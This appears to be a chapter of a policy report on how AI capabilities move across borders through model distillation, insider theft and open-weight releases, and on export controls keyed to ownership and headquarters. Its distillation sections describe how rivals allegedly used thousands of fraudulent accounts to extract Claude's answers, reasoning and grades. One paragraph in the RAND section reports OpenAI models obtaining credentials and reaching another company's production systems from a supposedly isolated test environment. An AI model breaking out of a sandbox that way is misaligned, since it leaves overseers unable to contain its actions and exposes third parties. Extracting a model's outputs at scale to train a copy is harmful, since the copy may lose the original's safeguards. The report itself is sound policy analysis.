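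## How do capabilities leave a company whose owners are all domestic?

Manus and Yandex took technology across a border by relocating or splitting up. A company that stays in its home country and has only domestic shareholders can also lose technology through its customers, employees or intruders, or by publishing it.

### What distillation copies

A language model produces text by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described how a small "student" model can learn to match the probabilities of a large "teacher". These probabilities contain more information than the chosen word alone because they also show how likely the other words were. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the finished text, so those who want to copy the model train a student to reproduce its answers. After enough examples,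 the student also answers new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

A customer can train a model on another model's reasoning and grades as well as its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of having Claude, Anthropic's model, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, so that a student model could learn the intermediate steps too. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades are useful in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. A student trained this way learns to write answers that Claude would grade highly, rather than to imitate Claude's text.

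Distillation does not transfer the weights, the training code or the record of failed experiments, all of which an owner with inside access could hand over. The student model's developer still needs chips, engineers and a competent base model. The student also learns little about subjects on which the teacher model refuses to answer. Anthropic thinks the student is unlikely to retain the teacher's safeguards, so any dangerous ability it does learn may come without them.

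### The accusations against Alibaba

In a February 2026 post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the three companies had used resellers to get around this. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

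On 10 June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, blaming operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) puts the alleged campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might make. A company can find such a campaign only by comparing accounts and noticing that hundreds of them send variations of the same request.

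Anthropic's reported numbers grew again in September with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the report names seven Chinese laboratories and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which allegedly used the answers to train three versions of Qwen. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) puts the number of accounts at just over 3,500. Anthropic treated them as a single operation because they all used the same fixed prompt. The June and September counts cover overlapping periods, but their numbers of accounts differ so much that adding the counts together would be a mistake.

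Anthropic is well placed to know that somebody harvested Claude's answers, because the traffic passed through its own systems. Identifying who did it is harder. In February the company claimed high confidence in its attribution, citing network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms, but it didn't publish the underlying records. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results.

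Some of the exchanges may have been used to serve customers rather than to train models. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their models' work. This would be closer to unauthorised resale, though the companies could also keep the answers as training data. Exame reports that, according to Anthropic, some exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and state-linked users. If the accusation is true, Chinese companies were sending their customers' confidential material to an American rival, and Beijing has as much reason to object to this as Washington does to distillation.

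Alibaba did not immediately answer requests for comment on the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026) also had no reply from the company for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September. He is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees that laboratories routinely distil their own models, but the dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because it supports export controls on chips and cites distillation to explain why Chinese laboratories have advanced so quickly despite them.

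None of these accusations involves any of Anthropic's shareholders. The alleged distillers needed accounts, which they could also have opened at a company with different owners.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. If both accusations are true, the chips may have contributed as much to K3's strength as Fable did.

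Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, which limits how much it could have contributed. A model of K3's size takes longer than that to build. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, but nobody has confirmed this. Developers can still adjust a model's behaviour in the last weeks before release. In February Anthropic said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. Fable's answers could therefore have improved K3, but could hardly have given it its basic capabilities.

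Users also noticed that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a statistical analysis in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. The most likely explanation is that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. But such text also circulates on the public internet, and the name doesn't show whether the text came from Fable or an older model.

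The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's uneven abilities as further evidence of distillation from Claude. The model does well on general tests but much worse on cyberattacks. Claude's safeguards block advanced requests on that subject, so its answers would contain few examples to learn from. The gap is consistent with distillation, but it would also appear if Moonshot had invested less in hacking skills, and Chinese models had trailed American ones on such tests since at least early 2025.

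Moonshot denied the accusations, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, which draws on CNN. Beijing had earlier called similar complaints from American companies groundless. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the company objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

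The American government repeated the charge more formally on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. They named six companies in all, called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and thought the Chinese government likely knew about it.

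A claim signed by three agencies carries more weight than a post on X. But their section on attribution names companies and models without showing how the agencies traced the traffic, and some of the details don't make sense. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. It also includes GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly exploited, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the charge about Fable, which may rest on intelligence that the agencies can't release, but for the public it remains an allegation.

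### What Washington did about distillation

Before the disputes over Alibaba and K3, the White House had framed the distillation of American models as a national security concern in an April 2026 memorandum, which the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes. That month, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share data on attempts to copy their models. In June, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

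The suspension was a company's decision about its own customers. Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*), so the government had no obvious rule to enforce. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions. Sanctions could make distillation more expensive for a company that needs dollars or foreign customers, but they are imposed only after the company has obtained the model's answers.

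In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI asked American companies to look for unusual accounts, exchange intelligence with cloud providers and resellers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would be less useful to distillers, but they would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake, who may not notice that their answers are worse.

### Linwei Ding and Google

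Google's parent, Alphabet, is an American company whose two founders hold a majority of the votes. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, worked for Google in California as a software engineer. According to the Justice Department, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

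He took documents about Google's AI data centres, but no model weights. The documents covered the design of Google's own chips and of its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming the chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. Google suspended his access more than a year and a half after the first uploads, and only after learning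 that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as his start-up's chief executive.

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not secret, because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected this defence, but it is a fair criticism of Google's security.

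Under American law, stealing trade secrets is economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the government received anything. The verdict therefore establishes the theft and whom Ding meant to benefit, but not that anyone in China built a machine from Google's designs.

Ding's access came from his job, and he would have had it whoever owned the company. An employee of a Chinese laboratory with only Chinese owners could take its designs in the same way to start a company in California. The reported travel restrictions on Chinese AI researchers suggest that officials in Beijing are aware of this risk.

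Much knowledge also moves without theft. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former AI executive at Apple. Antena 3 reports that he turned down an offer from a senior Apple executive and went back to China to start his own company. The United States now accuses Moonshot of copying, but no rule about shareholders would have applied to Yang's return to China.

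### RAND's security levels

A company can make theft harder. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways of attacking a company to obtain its weights. It also proposes five levels for grading a company's security, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

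| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources RAND assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
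| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Many ordinary companies can reach level 2 with good passwords, prompt updates and competent staff. To stop insiders from stealing the weights, a company has to restrict who can reach them, keep few copies, monitor how employees use their access and require more than one person for sensitive actions. Researchers dislike these rules because they slow down experiments. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

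No frontier company is publicly known to have shown an outside auditor in 2026 that it meets level 4 or 5. Companies do publish security targets, but these are little evidence of how they would perform against a real attack. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a security standard for its most capable models. It designed the standard to stop most non-state attackers and expressly excluded sophisticated insiders, which roughly corresponds to level 3 without its hardest part. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels in its safety framework and recommends higher ones as models become more capable.

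An accident at OpenAI shows why a company's assessment of its own security may be too optimistic. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2026, several OpenAI models obtained credentials and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, from a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Nobody stole weights, and the failure involved outbound traffic rather than an intrusion. But anyone who wants to copy a file out of a company's network also depends on a gap its engineers have overlooked.

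The attackers at levels 4 and 5 are states. If China's intelligence services make an American laboratory's weights one of their highest priorities, they will look at its computers, suppliers and staff, whether its shares belong to American pension funds or an Arab sovereign fund.

### Companies that publish their weights

Theft and distillation matter only if a company tries to keep its capabilities to itself. Many of China's leading AI companies publish the weights of their models. American companies such as Meta pioneered these open-weight models, but Woodward and Rogoyski think Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, now lead in them.

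Chinese laboratories have commercial reasons for letting users download their models. They have fewer chips and less money than their American competitors, and users who download a model supply their own computing power. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users because it lacked capacity. Chelsey Tam, an analyst at Morningstar, told CNN that many organisations like to host a model themselves because they keep control of their data.

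By the tests described earlier, the Chinese government has strong influence over these companies, and it could have discouraged the publication of K3 in several ways. But Moonshot showed the model at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where President Xi Jinping presented China as a responsible steward of AI. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A government with great power over a company may still value worldwide adoption of the company's models more than secrecy.

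Beijing can also change its policy. In October it proposed export rules with a threshold of two trillion parameters, and K3 has 2.8 trillion. The draft exempts technology that companies have already published, so the rules would not apply to K3, but officials might have a say over a successor of the same size before its first release.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of what Moonshot handed over. The British and American institutes published it on 23 July, a few days before the planned release of the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Decoder reports an average of 76% for the leading American models.

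The second test was the attack on a simulated company network described earlier, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended companies on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

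Real companies are harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders, imposes no penalty for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route to success. K3's overall cyber rating is also uncertain, because the institutes based it on ExploitBench alone. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further for attacks, so it could exceed its first scores.

How much a recipient gains from K3 depends on what it had before. The American government can use better models from American companies, so the release gave it little new ability to attack networks, though American engineers can study how Moonshot built the model. A small state or criminal group without access to the best closed models gained much more. According to NDTV, AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was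 six to ten months for most of 2025. A company that publishes the weights of a leading model therefore gives everyone abilities that only closed models had months earlier.

### How much could removing a foreign owner help?

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when a foreign owner noticeably affects the risk of losing capabilities and when the other routes obscure that effect. Suppose that each year an AI company with a foreign owner has a 5% chance of losing its weights through the owner's access, 10% through outside theft and 5% through an insider. It also has a 30% chance that a rival distils a valuable ability from its model. Assume that these events are independent and that the company doesn't publish its weights.

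The chance that nothing leaves is the product of the chances that each route stays closed: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.569. The chance of at least one transfer is therefore 43.1%. If a domestic buyer replaces the foreign owner and removes that route completely, the chance falls only to 40.2%, because distillation accounts for so much of the total.

Distillation doesn't copy weights, however, and a government may care mainly about the weights. If we exclude distillation, the annual chance of losing them falls from 18.8% to 14.5% with the change of owner, a reduction of almost a quarter. Over five years at the same rates, the chance would fall from about 65% to 54%.

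| Chance through the owner's access | At least one transfer in a year | Loss of the weights in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (domestic owner) | 40.2% | 14.5% |
| 5% | 43.1% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 70.1% | 57.3% |

If the owner's chance is 50%, as it might be if the owner can order employees to share their work, the company will more likely than not lose the weights, and replacing the owner is the most useful thing a government could do. The answer therefore depends on how much access the owner actually has. For a sovereign fund with nonvoting shares, the chance is probably far below 50%.

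In the middle case, better security can reduce the risk of losing the weights as much as a sale can. If the company keeps its foreign owner, with a 5% risk of loss through that owner, but halves the risk of outside theft to 5%, the total chance of losing the weights is 14.3%. That is slightly lower than with a domestic owner and the old security.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A foreign owner might help a spy get hired, in which case removing the owner would also lower the insider risk, and the benefit would be larger than the table shows. But a foreign intelligence service that loses its access through a shareholder may put more effort into recruiting an engineer or breaking into the network, which would make the benefit smaller.

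## Do controls based on a customer's headquarters or parent company work?

A government can limit who may buy AI technology even if it cannot prevent every theft. American officials and AI companies do this mostly by nationality, refusing customers from China or requiring a licence to supply them. But a customer, like an AI company, can have several nationalities. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, is Singaporean by location and Chinese by parent company.

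A seller that checks only the customer's location will accept this subsidiary, and so will a seller that only checks names against a blacklist, unless the subsidiary itself is listed. To reject it, the seller needs a rule about owners or parent companies.

### Sales to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026). Constantin called this route a "Singapore side door" in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026).

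All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with suspected ties to China's military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court as "arbitrary and capricious", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. The list restricts the Pentagon's purchases but doesn't forbid American companies from selling to the listed firms. No other American rule broadly barred AI services to their foreign subsidiaries, so the sales were legal. How the subsidiaries used the models is not public.

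OpenAI blocks customers in mainland China and Hong Kong. Elsewhere it serves some Chinese-owned companies if it can enforce its safeguards there and monitor for distillation. It told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". Google sells in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. It concedes that geographic limits alone don't stop skilled actors.

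Anthropic has the strictest policy of the three. In September 2025 it extended its ban on customers in China to companies under Chinese control anywhere in the world. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in China or another country where Anthropic does not sell. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operate.

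Some Chinese companies found a way around the ban, and Anthropic closed that loophole in early July 2026, 최 reported in *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매*. The article also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration. He thinks nobody should supply the most advanced models to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies use them.

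Anthropic's experience suggests that a ban based on ownership achieves little against customers who lie about their identity. Its accusations against Alibaba cover months when the ban was already in force, and the alleged distillers had opened accounts under false identities. OpenAI, which accepts some Chinese-owned companies as customers, was able to identify the Alibaba-affiliated users it suspended in June. A customer that buys under its own name has something to lose if the seller closes its account, but it can also hide distillation among its ordinary business traffic. No comparable public figures show how much Anthropic and OpenAI each lost to distillation under their policies.

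### The Affiliates Rule

The US government has its own ownership test, though it is not currently in force. It builds on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. For years the department's export-control bureau, BIS, applied the list only to the companies named on it and to their branches that were not legally separate. A listed company could therefore set up a subsidiary that American exporters could lawfully supply, as long as the goods stayed there.

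The Affiliates Rule changed this on 29 September 2025. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, the restrictions automatically apply to any company at least 50% owned by one or more companies on the list. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that listed owners' stakes count together, so two listed firms with 25% each are enough. It adds that a company covered by the rule also counts as a restricted owner of the companies below it.

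Suppose a listed firm owns 60% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C. The rule applies to B because the listed firm owns at least half of it. B then counts as a restricted owner, so the rule also applies to C, even though the listed firm's economic share in C is only 30% (0.60 × 0.50).

Now suppose the same listed firm owns 49% of company D and thousands of small investors hold the rest. The listed firm wins every vote and appoints the chief executive. The ownership test does not cover D, although the listed firm has more power over D than over C and receives a larger share of D's profits.

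An exporter still can't treat D as an ordinary customer. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) explains that a significant minority stake, shared directors or other signs of control are a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before shipping. The ownership calculation is therefore enough for the easy cases, but the exporter has to judge companies deliberately structured to stay below 50%.

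The test can also restrict a company that its listed owner no longer controls. Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chip maker Nexperia, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the restrictions applied to Nexperia as soon as the rule took effect. After the Amsterdam court's order in October 2025, Wingtech could no longer direct Nexperia, but on a plain reading of the rule, its ownership would still have been enough to restrict the company.

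China's commerce ministry adopted a similar test on 9 October 2025, when it announced controls on rare earths, metals that chip and car makers need. It said it would generally refuse licences for buyers on its own control lists and for subsidiaries in which those buyers held at least 50%. After Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce at the end of October, each government suspended its rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) then moved the date to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason.

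The Affiliates Rule applied for only six weeks, which is too short to judge whether it kept technology from anyone. It would not have stopped the sales in Singapore. It covers owners on the Entity List or a list of military end users, and certain sanctioned persons, but not owners on the Pentagon's 1260H list. It also applies to exports, and BIS had long held that using software on someone else's server is not an export.

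### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

Since 2023, BIS has required exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that this rule applies worldwide. Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell the chips to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, even though Alibaba was not on the Entity List.

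But it could apparently rent them, because BIS's old opinions on cloud services also exempted computing power, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips.

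The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this trade on 19 November 2026 with the interim rule that also removed the control on model weights. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a foreign data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. BIS again identifies these companies by where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered.

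The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the official measure of a chip's computing power. BIS calculates TPP by doubling the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplying by the numbers' length in bits. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 495 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. National Law Review uses the more exact figure of 15,832 and calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold. It takes 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to exceed it.

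This is a low limit for a company that wants to train a frontier model. A customer running 757 H100s at 40% of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training-run threshold in Beijing's proposed export controls. The same chips would be enough for many experiments or for running a finished model for a modest number of users.

A data-centre company can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of *linked data centres*, which are sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the calculation as covering what one data centre or linked group supplies. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without reaching the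 threshold at any of them. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connecting the sites would make them linked, but it could still use them for separate experiments.

The rule also applies after the sale. If an operator bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, it must get a licence for the change. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

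Using a middleman doesn't necessarily avoid the requirement either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that it also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. On this reading, BIS might have authority over sales like those in Singapore if the AI company ran its model on enough chips in a foreign data centre.

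The rule would not apply if the model ran in Texas. Chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the BIS rule does not cover computing power rented from the United States. Under this rule, a Chinese company can therefore rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without a licence, while its supplier in Malaysia needs one to provide 758. The difference makes some sense if the purpose is control, because American officials can order a data centre in Virginia to disconnect a customer, but until they do, the customer gets the same computing power as it would from chips abroad.

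BIS also exempted computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content. ByteDance could therefore rent any number of chips in Malaysia to recommend videos, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security, but Congress passed a statute in 2024 partly because of TikTok's recommender system. The exemption depends on the customer's honesty, because the same chips can also train language models.

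The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned these rentals when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites the companies involved to report themselves. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously supported the still-pending Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control such rentals. John Moolenaar of the House China committee nonetheless praised BIS for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

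### The exemption for American companies

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt, but the supplier must report each month who received the chips and how many. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the reports must name the parties' ultimate parents and any further users.

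The exemption assumes that an American company is less likely to let the chips or their computing power reach China. There is a reasonable argument for this based on jurisdiction. American authorities can search the parent's offices, fine it and prosecute its managers, none of which is easy with a family firm in Johor. They have these powers even if the company's shares belong to a sovereign fund in Abu Dhabi. BIS's test, which looks at headquarters rather than shareholders, therefore fits this argument.

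However, a US headquarters does not make a company more cautious about its customers. OpenAI and Google are both based in the United States, and both sold to the Singapore subsidiaries because the law allowed it. An American data centre in Malaysia employs local technicians, faces the same risk of theft and competes for the same customers as its neighbours. A Singaporean operator still has to apply for a licence, even if it has better physical security and stricter checks than an American one.

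BIS accepts part of this objection. WilmerHale points out that the control on remote computing has no exception for American-run data centres. An American operator can install 5,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese laboratory. BIS thus trusts the operator to keep the chips but not to choose all its customers. Data on how often chips go missing from American and foreign data centres would help show whether even this limited trust is justified.

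The trust may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) mentions recent comments by President Trump about possible restrictions on data centres that American companies run abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

### Spyware vendors and the case for a simple rule

The Atlantic Council argues that controls that target named companies and countries already lag behind changes in the market. Its evidence comes from commercial spyware, software for secretly breaking into phones and computers. In 2013 dozens of countries added spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls, but some states never joined and others enforced it loosely.

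The think tank's Mythical Beasts project, which maps the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around restrictions. After export controls cut the Israeli vendor QuaDream off from European customers, it reached them through a subsidiary outside Israel. Investors' money also crossed borders in ways that made the beneficial owners hard to trace.

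In this comparison, the companies that moved were sellers escaping controls at home. In Singapore, the sellers stayed under American jurisdiction and the buyers used subsidiaries. The ultimate-parent test, which BIS uses for chips, was designed for such buyers because it treats a new subsidiary as having its parent's nationality from the day it opens. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against blacklists and location rules, but a weaker one against that test.

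The table shows how the two American tests would treat several customers. The November rule also covers computing power provided *for* a Chinese company, which matters for the last customer.

| Customer | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Headquarters or ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company that is on no list | Not caught | Caught |
| Company C, in which a listed Chinese firm has a 30% economic share | Caught | Depends on who controls C |
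| Company D, 49% owned and controlled by a listed Chinese firm | Red flag for the exporter | Probably caught, because of the control |
| Start-up that moved from Beijing to Singapore with its founders, who own it | Not caught | Probably not caught |
| Malaysian company that trains models for a Chinese laboratory | Not caught | Caught if the supplier knows |

The start-up in the fourth row resembles Manus after it left China. Beijing still considered its technology Chinese, while an American chip seller could have treated the company as Singaporean. A company that has really moved may deserve this treatment, but under a headquarters test, a company whose engineers still work in Chengdu would receive it too.

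Supporters of a simple rule can argue that it is useful even if some companies evade it. A compliance officer can usually find a large company's headquarters in minutes, without judging its intentions. A barred company has to work through a front, whose owners will want money for risking prosecution. The company can't enforce a contract with the front, and it may lose its computing power in the middle of a training run. If its shares trade on a stock exchange, it also has to hide the arrangement from its auditors. A smuggler may find this trouble worthwhile for a few dozen chips, but the expense, the difficulty and the risk of discovery grow with the size of the operation.

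The case of the rented chips partly supports this reply. Chinese companies rented computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere, apparently because the 2023 rule had made the chips difficult to buy. But they could continue simply because the rule didn't cover renting, which suggests that a rule has to cover the obvious substitutes from the start.

The reply is much weaker for access to a model. Opening an account takes minutes and, judging by Anthropic's figures, someone can run thousands at once. A data centre needs land, electricity and expensive hardware, and its owner can't reopen it under another name overnight. A ban by headquarters is therefore likely to hinder a determined buyer of computing power far more than one who only wants a model's answers.

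The spyware evidence cannot settle how well such rules work overall, because it records the vendors that got around the controls but few of the sales that companies abandoned in response. Evidence on the November rule will have the same gap. BIS can also weaken or strengthen that rule through its licensing decisions, which it makes case by case.

### Checking owners, customers and use

The Atlantic Council would extend *beneficial-ownership disclosure* to the full chain of AI resellers and business customers to catch front companies. It suggests starting by expanding the Affiliates Rule. Foley Hoag thinks exporters could not comply with that rule without knowing who ultimately owns their foreign customers. The government's public screening list does not include the affiliates the rule covers, so each exporter has to research them or pay someone else to do it.

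Ownership disclosures can be unreliable because a nominee can sign a false declaration and few sellers can check a chain of companies through several countries. Checking became harder in the United States in March 2025, when the Treasury stopped requiring companies formed there to report their beneficial owners to it. The owners of a front company in Delaware may therefore be as difficult to identify as those of one in the Caribbean.

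The Atlantic Council also wants officials to track individuals such as officers and controlling owners of restricted companies, because people from the spyware trade routinely reappear under new company names. Tracking them could expose a front company that passes every ownership test, but it could also cast suspicion on an engineer who has cut all ties with a restricted company, perhaps because he disliked its work for the army.

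*Customer verification* means checking who is behind an account or a contract. The November rule requires a chip seller to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another covered country owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore advises companies that own, finance or supply foreign data centres to review their customers' ownership.

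Examining customers closely is practical for large chip rentals because there are few of them. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $16.6 million a year, and a customer who spends that much expects to sign documents and attend meetings. A company that sells model subscriptions to millions of users can't examine each one that closely. It can ask for a passport or a company registration, but customers can borrow or buy these.

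Verification also depends on who does it. A January 2026 BIS rule set conditions for licences to sell certain advanced chips to China itself (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS can check the laboratory's work fairly easily, but for the screening it relies on a company under Chinese jurisdiction, and the Chinese government may want the users BIS is trying to keep out to have access.

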